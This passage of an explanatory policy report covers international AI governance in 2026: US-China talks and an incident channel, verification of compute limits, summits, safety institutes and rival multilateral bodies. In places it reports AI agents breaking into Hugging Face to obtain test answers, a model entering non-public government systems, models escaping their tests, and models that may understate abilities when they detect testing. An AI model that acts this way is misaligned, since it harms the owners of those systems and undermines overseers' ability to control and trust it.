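### What outsiders can't know

Nobody outside these programmes can say how often military models fail, or whether a commander has ever stopped using one because it was unsafe. The civilian incidents of 2026 became public because companies disclosed them or victims noticed. If a military had a similar accident on a classified network, it would have no duty to tell the public, and its government might not tell its allies.

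Outsiders also don't know which safeguards remain in classified versions of AI models. In 2025 Anthropic announced models for American security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Fewer refusals are reasonable for an analyst who studies weapons, but they also mean that outsiders can learn little about these models from public tests of Claude.

The United States reveals more about its military and secret programmes than China or Russia does. American courts published the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic, and members of Congress with clearance can question officials in private. China has no independent court or opposition party that could force a similar disclosure, and Russia reveals even less. More evidence of problems will therefore come from the United States, whether or not its programmes are the least careful.

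## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other about dangerous AI events. Both promises are only a few sentences long. The two governments have no known signed agreement on AI, and by early December there was no public sign that the channel was working.

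### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | What both governments announced about AI | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | That they had met | Each side's complaints about the other |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Nothing | China: a new AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | Ministers in New York | That they had discussed AI | US: it had proposed an alert system |
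| 23–25 September 2026 | Summit in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | US: the leaders will say "super intelligence" instead of AI |
| 19 November 2026 | Summit in Shenzhen | Nothing new in writing | US: "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks lacked the technical capacity to assess frontier models and had no authority over them. The change of president is a simpler explanation, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day and might have let even well-staffed talks lapse.

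The second attempt began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China listed an AI dialogue among the results, but the United States published no matching statement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, but it agreed by the end of that week's summit.

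Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen for about an hour. Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

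### Two versions of one promise

The September promises appear in two separate texts. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
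| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The obvious difference is the White House's use of "super intelligence". Read literally, the term would cover no system in use today, but Trump uses it for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The difference is probably just a label, though a government could use it as an excuse not to report an awkward incident. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the new term, but China's text doesn't mention this, and Xi was still saying "AI" in Shenzhen.

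The two sides also describe the purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, which China's summary doesn't mention. The US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

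### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public evidence of a separate round of AI talks in November. On 17 November the exchange was still due but had no announced date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the channel. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

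The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But the meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade and Taiwan, so there can't have been much time to discuss how to test a model. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published who staffs it or what would trigger a call, and there is no sign that anyone has used or tested it.

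### What an incident channel needs

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). One difference is that the American and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles, whereas an AI incident will probably start inside a company.

Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in and OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials would have spent those five days investigating an attack by some 700 agents without knowing whether an American intelligence agency had sent them.

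This is plausible. EconoTimes reports that in June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

The channel first needs a definition of an incident. Bessent's standard was a possible threat to national security. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so an American official could reasonably have decided that the break-in didn't qualify. It would be easier to apply a definition based on what the AI did, such as entering computers in the other country without being told to. Officials could then send a warning before anyone had estimated the damage. They would still need to set a minimum level of seriousness, or the channel would be flooded with trivial cases.

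Each side also needs a named office that can reach both the developer and the country's leaders at any hour. No federal law requires OpenAI to tell the US government about such a break-in, so American officials might learn of it from the news at the same time as their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement.

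A phone line also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer in a crisis. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

The time limit should be much shorter than five days. The United States could send a first notice within 24 hours of the developer suspecting that its model was involved, saying that the agents might be American, that the government had not sent them, and that the company was trying to stop them. A full explanation could follow later. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted five months after Chernobyl, is a precedent. It requires a government to notify affected countries "forthwith" of the time, place and nature of an accident. Swedish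 instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted anything, but the victim of an AI intrusion may have no independent way to identify the source, so it depends more on an honest notice.

Finally, the two governments need rules to protect secrets. To stop the agents, the Chinese company would need to know which network addresses they were using and which systems they had entered. It wouldn't need the model's weights or any details of its training. Information about the software flaw that let the agents in would be harder to share. Chinese engineers would need it to repair their systems, but American officials might fear that Chinese spies would use the flaw elsewhere. OpenAI would also have to reveal that it had a stronger unreleased model. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing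 sensitive.

Even with all this in place, the government receiving the call might not believe it, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway model. It would want proof, such as the developer's records of the test, which the company would probably prefer to keep private. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes also cites, warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

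These are hard questions, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism only requires both sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, and doesn't depend on strategic trust.

### Who could make a deal work?

Asia Society lists five jobs that a government has to combine to negotiate seriously about frontier AI: testing models, judging security risks, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting decisions from top leaders. In both the United States and China, these jobs are spread across institutions that may not work well together.

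| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test models | CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear laboratories | CAICT and state-backed laboratories |
| Who can restrict one | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The CAC, for public services |
| Who has led the talks | The Treasury | He Lifeng, who oversees trade talks with the United States |

If Bessent and He agreed that both countries would test new models for help with biological weapons and exchange the results, each government would still have to build a system to carry out the deal. CAISI knows how to run such tests but can't make a company take part. The Treasury has a small staff and no traditional role in AI. In China, the experts who could do the testing have no authority to negotiate or to give orders to developers. The CAC can delay a chatbot's release, but its standard test has no questions about pathogens. China's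 foreign ministry could explain the deal to the world but lacks the rank to direct the CAC or the security services.

CAISI and CnAISDA are also mismatched in form, since CAISI is an agency and CnAISDA is a network. One of the network's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to invite.

Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants third parties to get such weapons. Most of the incidents of 2026 involved hacking, but that is a more sensitive subject because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure.

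The mismatch is a bigger problem for joint testing than for an incident channel, because an official can pass on a warning without evaluating a model. It may also partly reflect the low priority given to the issue, since Trump or Xi could quickly name a lead agency, although building its expertise would take longer.

### Chips and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that chips were not on the agenda in New York. The United States tightened the controls again shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new controls among the threats to the détente.

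In the race model's terms, the controls may protect the American lead but increase hostility. They also make verification harder, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to keep inspectors from counting its hardware.

The other main dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors.

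Distillation matters for safety because a developer can copy a model's skills without its precautions. A distilled model may be good at finding software flaws but have none of the original's filters or monitoring. Distillation also shortens the lead that a careful developer could otherwise use for testing.

The accusations also make joint safety work harder. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, but officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for technology to copy.

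The tone in Washington and Beijing doesn't help either. In early September Bessent, who would soon lead the New York talks, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

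### What unofficial talks have contributed

Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. Their best-known forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing the participants agreed on red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who also helped convene CnAISDA, has signed the forum's red-line statements alongside Western colleagues.

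These statements aren't binding, but shared wording helps because two governments can't agree to report dangerous models until they have some common idea of what makes a model dangerous.

Unofficial work can also reach companies directly. Concordia AI, which Asia Society calls the most active link between the American and Chinese safety communities, helped write the risk framework that DeepSeek's release policy refers to. The official dialogue has not yet produced a comparable result. Asia Society also finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, so American negotiators may be missing much of what those researchers know.

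### How could either side check a promise?

The September promises hardly need verification, because they don't limit what anyone can build. Verification would matter for a stronger agreement, such as one to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before anyone uses it.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival would learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | Very large data centres | Little that it can't already see | In use |
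| Chip location checks | Chips that have left their declared country | Where a country's computing power is | Technically simple, but China distrusts it |
| Training records on chips | Secret training on declared chips | Little, if the design is good | Research stage |
| On-site inspections | False declarations about a data centre | Its layout, security and perhaps its customers | Possible soon, with consent |
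| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Test questions and a model's weaknesses | Ready for open-weight models |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and faked results | Whatever the person knows | Depends on legal protection |

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide from satellites. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and might average 40% of that in training. The run would then need 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, those chips would use roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. A run of 10^25 operations would need a tenth as much and would fit into an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellite images also don't show whether a building is being used to train a new model or serve an old one.

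A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server with a reply that only that chip could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Shanghai. But in July 2025, after American legislators proposed mandatory tracking, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. China would probably accept a location check only if its own engineers could examine the design. The check would also miss Chinese-made chips unless China agreed to include them.

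Monitoring the training itself is more ambitious. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which works roughly like this:

1. Chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each declared model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read their fingerprints.
4. They rerun parts of the declared training to see whether it produces the same fingerprints.

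The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. If a share p of the chips took part in secret training and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 2% of the chips took part, 150 checks give a 95% chance, whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or a million. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the method depends on an accurate count of all the chips. Rivals would also have to trust that nobody could tamper with the records.

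Inspectors could visit data centres without any new technology. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. Data centres would need similar protections, since they hold customers' data as well as model weights.

Shared evaluations could begin sooner, because CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models without asking permission. Chinese institutes can't do the same with the best American models, whose weights are secret. Each side could run an agreed test on its own models and exchange the scores, but would have to trust the other's figures. Some test questions, particularly about pathogens, are too dangerous to share widely. Scores may also understate what a model can do if it detects that it is being tested.

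Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as an order to falsify a test, but they may come forward late. Pasechnik revealed the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention against it. Protection is also uneven. California's SB 53 protects people who report dangers at AI companies, while a Chinese engineer who told a foreign government about a secret project could face spying charges.

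None of these methods would reliably detect a small team that adapts downloaded model weights on a few servers. Governments could therefore verify limits on the largest training runs much sooner than they could verify a general promise to keep AI under control.

### Are the talks a cover for delay?

Sceptics can argue that the two governments are talking to avoid doing anything harder. Two and a half years after Geneva, they have published a few sentences that don't oblige any developer to test a model or slow down. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails in the same week that he agreed to the channel. A dialogue lets both leaders appear responsible while their companies carry on as before. American hawks can add that the talks give China time to catch up.

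But there is little sign that these talks have replaced other action, as they would have to if they were a cover for delay. Washington made its accusations about distillation two weeks before the September summit and tightened its chip controls before the November one, so China hasn't gained any obvious relief. Trump opposed a federal safety law for reasons unrelated to the talks. Harjani expects the channel to change little about the competition but considers it a useful and readily achievable way to build confidence. A channel that kept one accident from being mistaken for an attack would be worth having even if both countries kept competing.

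Agreements between rival powers often start slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first treaty limiting strategic weapons until 1972. A nine-year gap would be far too long for AI, because developers release stronger models every few months.

The sceptics' charge is easy to test. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could name an office on each side, publish a definition of an incident and schedule a drill without giving up any chips or secrets. If they haven't done even that by the spring, it will be hard to argue that the talks are serious.

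## What have summits, the United Nations and new international bodies achieved?

International efforts have produced scientific reports, joint tests and many voluntary promises, but no treaty that limits what a frontier developer may do. The clearest success came from the Seoul summit of 2024, after which nine companies published safety frameworks for the first time. The newest projects, a Chinese-led organisation and a British-led compact, haven't yet visibly changed what any developer does.

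### Four summits

| Summit | What its main text says about severe risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign |
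| Paris, February 2025 | General language about safe and trustworthy AI | About 60 countries, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | General language about secure and trustworthy AI | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let Britain's institute do this. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and five developers now have testing agreements with the American centre, CAISI. The promise changed what companies do, but slowly, and they can still withdraw.

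In Seoul, ministers planned to propose shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. These would have given governments a common standard for when a model is too dangerous. The Paris declaration contains no such thresholds.

The Paris declaration supported an observatory to track how much energy AI uses, and the International Energy Agency opened one two months later. This was useful, but it is unrelated to severe risk.

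At the New Delhi summit, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published usage data in 2025, so the summit deserves little credit for the first promise.

### Who kept the Seoul promise?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so.

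In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. The other eight included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Bengio and colleagues also count 12, but their figure covers every company that published or updated a framework during 2025.

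Three of the 12 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can have prompted at most nine. The timing suggests that it prompted several. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the deadline.

Some companies complied only nominally. xAI published a draft that didn't apply to its existing models, promised a final version within three months, and took six. Four signatories have also softened or dropped their pledges to pause, which were the harder part of the commitment. The Seoul text sets no penalty for doing so, and no other signatory is known to have challenged them.

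### From safety to opportunity

The first summit in the series was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

The United States and Britain, which both refused to sign the Paris declaration, had different complaints. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text didn't do enough on national security or explain how global governance would work in practice. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government neglects AI safety.

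*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the change as a Western retreat from safety. It cites the Paris and New Delhi summits, the renaming of the British and American institutes, and a 2025 G7 statement. The report also promotes China's role in AI governance, which gives Yao a reason to emphasise Western failings, but its account of the summits matches the summits' texts.

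The shift is partly due to a change of government in Washington and partly to the growth of the summits. Bletchley brought together 28 countries to discuss frontier AI. New Delhi had roughly three times as many, most of them without a frontier developer. Many of these countries care most about access to AI, so a text that all of them can sign will probably give more space to access than to pathogens.

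### The network of institutes

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China isn't a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

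The members compare testing methods and run joint tests. One of these, which Singapore led in 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English:

1. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to jailbreak the models.
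3. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People who spoke the language checked the judgements.

The safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. Most large tests rely on automated judges, so if a judge misreads an answer in Telugu, for instance, a government could think a model is safe in that language when it isn't.

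The test dealt mostly with everyday harms, and there is no sign that either developer changed its model because of it. It mainly benefited the institutes, which learned where their methods fail. This practice is useful when a dangerous model appears and testers have only days to examine it, as Britain and the United States had with Kimi K3.

### The International AI Safety Report

The leaders at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired it since. Bengio and colleagues describe how they produced the second edition, published in February 2026:

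1. A team of more than 30 writers summarises the existing research.
2. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
3. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on the full draft.
4. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Governments advise on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, but cannot veto it. By contrast, they approve the UN climate panel's main summaries line by line. The AI report can therefore be blunter, but governments are also freer to ignore it.

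The nominating bodies listed for 2026 are the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 states, including China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine. The United States had a nominee for the first edition but isn't listed for the second, even though American companies build the strongest models. Russia isn't listed either.

The 2026 edition concludes that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Jailbreaking has become harder, but people can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The report recommends no policies, but finds that developers can make systems more robust by layering several safeguards. It also warns that testing before release has become less reliable.

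In November 2026, Britain's institute similarly found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

It is hard to name a government or company that changed course because of the report. Its influence probably comes through the people who worked on it. Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of the report's senior advisers, each chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which developers now have strong reasons to follow.

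### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue is an annual meeting where governments discuss the evidence. Neither body covers military AI programmes, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

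The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US government called the panel an overreach, although two of the panel's members are American.

Yao reports that the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, covered the panel's preliminary findings. It is too early to expect much from either body. The panel partly duplicates Bengio's report, although the two are meant to complement each other. The UN's advantage is that it includes every state, including dozens that had no say in the Bletchley text.

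### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026, after escapes and break-ins that summer, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and move beyond human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting.

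Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under licensing, a developer would need permission to build or release certain models. Trump's June order had expressly disclaimed any such requirement.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a sequence of three steps, according to Roytburg:

1. States start with small agreements that all of them can accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
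2. They build systems to verify one another's commitments.
3. They set up a global alert system for AI incidents.

A new ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans making them by any means. In 2004 the Security Council also required every state to outlaw their production by terrorists and other private groups. A new ban would matter more if it required states to make developers test whether their models could help someone make these weapons. The Council could impose that requirement, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, could veto it.

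Biological weapons are still a sensible place to start. Trump rejects global control of AI, but he told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He may therefore be more open to a rule about pathogens than to one about AI in general.

Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Any global testing rule would have to address that objection, for example by guaranteeing that a country whose developers pass the tests won't lose access to chips on safety grounds.

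The Council session produced no known resolution. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel that week, but not as a result of the session, since Washington had proposed the channel before anyone addressed the Council. Xi Jinping's call that week for human control of AI can't be credited to the session either, because he had said much the same in July.

### Rival projects

| | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Manchester Compact | American policy |
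|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 founding states, then at least eight more | The G20, if its members agree | None; deals with single states and companies |
| Main aim | Wider access to AI and a larger role for developing countries | Human control of frontier AI | Keeping the American lead |
| On severe risk | "Safe" development as a general aim | Openness about risks, incident reports and independent checks | No global rules; an incident channel with China |
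| Status in December 2026 | Founding agreement signed | Proposal | In force |

China first proposed WAICO in July 2025. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists its original goals as cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinated governance. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The official summary of the agreement doesn't mention any duty to test models or report incidents.

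The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and five other countries signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No major Western democracy has joined.

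Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China is more sceptical. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, but wants to see a broader range of countries join.

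The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) may help a health ministry in Laos get a good, cheap model and also leave it dependent on the Chinese company that supplies it. For safety, it matters more whether WAICO tests the AI it spreads. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise, and an exchange of information about threats, but did not assign this work to anyone. WAICO could do it, though there is no public sign that it has started. Its members probably have more influence over Chinese developers than Western governments do, because those developers want to sell to them.

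Britain's Manchester Compact deals much more directly with severe risk. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree to it at their summit in Manchester, scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office says Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami this December. These will give the first real indication of what developers would be expected to do under the compact.

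The principle of independent checks could lead to conflict with the companies. In the exchange published by Byrne, the MP told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but a compact that lets the developer decide what to remove would add little to current practice.

Politico, in an analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable as further obstacles. It compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown had the advantage that almost every government was already losing money, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 frightened people but did little economic damage.

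If the G20 can't agree, Britain could go ahead with willing states. They might still have a large market between them, especially if they included the EU, but without the United States and China they would have no authority over what most frontier developers do in their home countries. A state can join WAICO and still support the compact, and China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia belong to both WAICO and the G20.

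The American government has no equivalent body and doesn't want one. At the New Delhi summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, yet it signed the summit declaration that week. Washington seems willing to accept non-binding statements, but not an institution that could tell American companies what to do.

### Do norms matter without enforcement?

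The argument for norms is that they can give laws a starting point. Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024. The EU asked for them in its code in 2025, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2026. Legislators might have had the same idea without the Seoul promises, since some companies already had frameworks, but it is easier to require something that a dozen companies have publicly called reasonable.

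Norms can also spread to countries whose governments don't impose them. DeepSeek's December policy refers to the voluntary red lines that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published 17 months earlier, although DeepSeek hadn't signed the Seoul commitments and no law required the reference.

Reputation also gives governments a reason to take part. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more incentive to show that they share foreign concerns about safety. She isn't sure whether their words will lead to action.

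The international rules on how much capital banks must hold are a precedent. They aren't legally binding, but most large economies have written them into law. Those countries already had regulators with power over banks, though. The American government has no comparable authority over frontier models, so there might be nobody in Washington to apply a good international standard.

Sceptics can point to the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their tests or attacked outside systems, even though all four companies had signed the commitments in Seoul and published frameworks. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm, and a badly configured test computer is a more ordinary failure. But these companies had promised the most, and their promises didn't lead them to check whether their test environments were sealed.

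Voluntary texts can also delay stronger measures. Burnham's decision to put international principles first, for instance, may leave developers in London without legal duties for another year. Shared knowledge also has limits, because a company that fears its rivals may agree with all of Bengio's report and still cut its testing short.

The record suggests that international norms have had a modest effect. They have changed what companies publish and whom companies allow to test their models, and they have given legislators something to copy. They have done much less to make governments keep their commitments. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Fourteen months later it revoked the order that required developers to share their safety tests, and the other signatories could only object.
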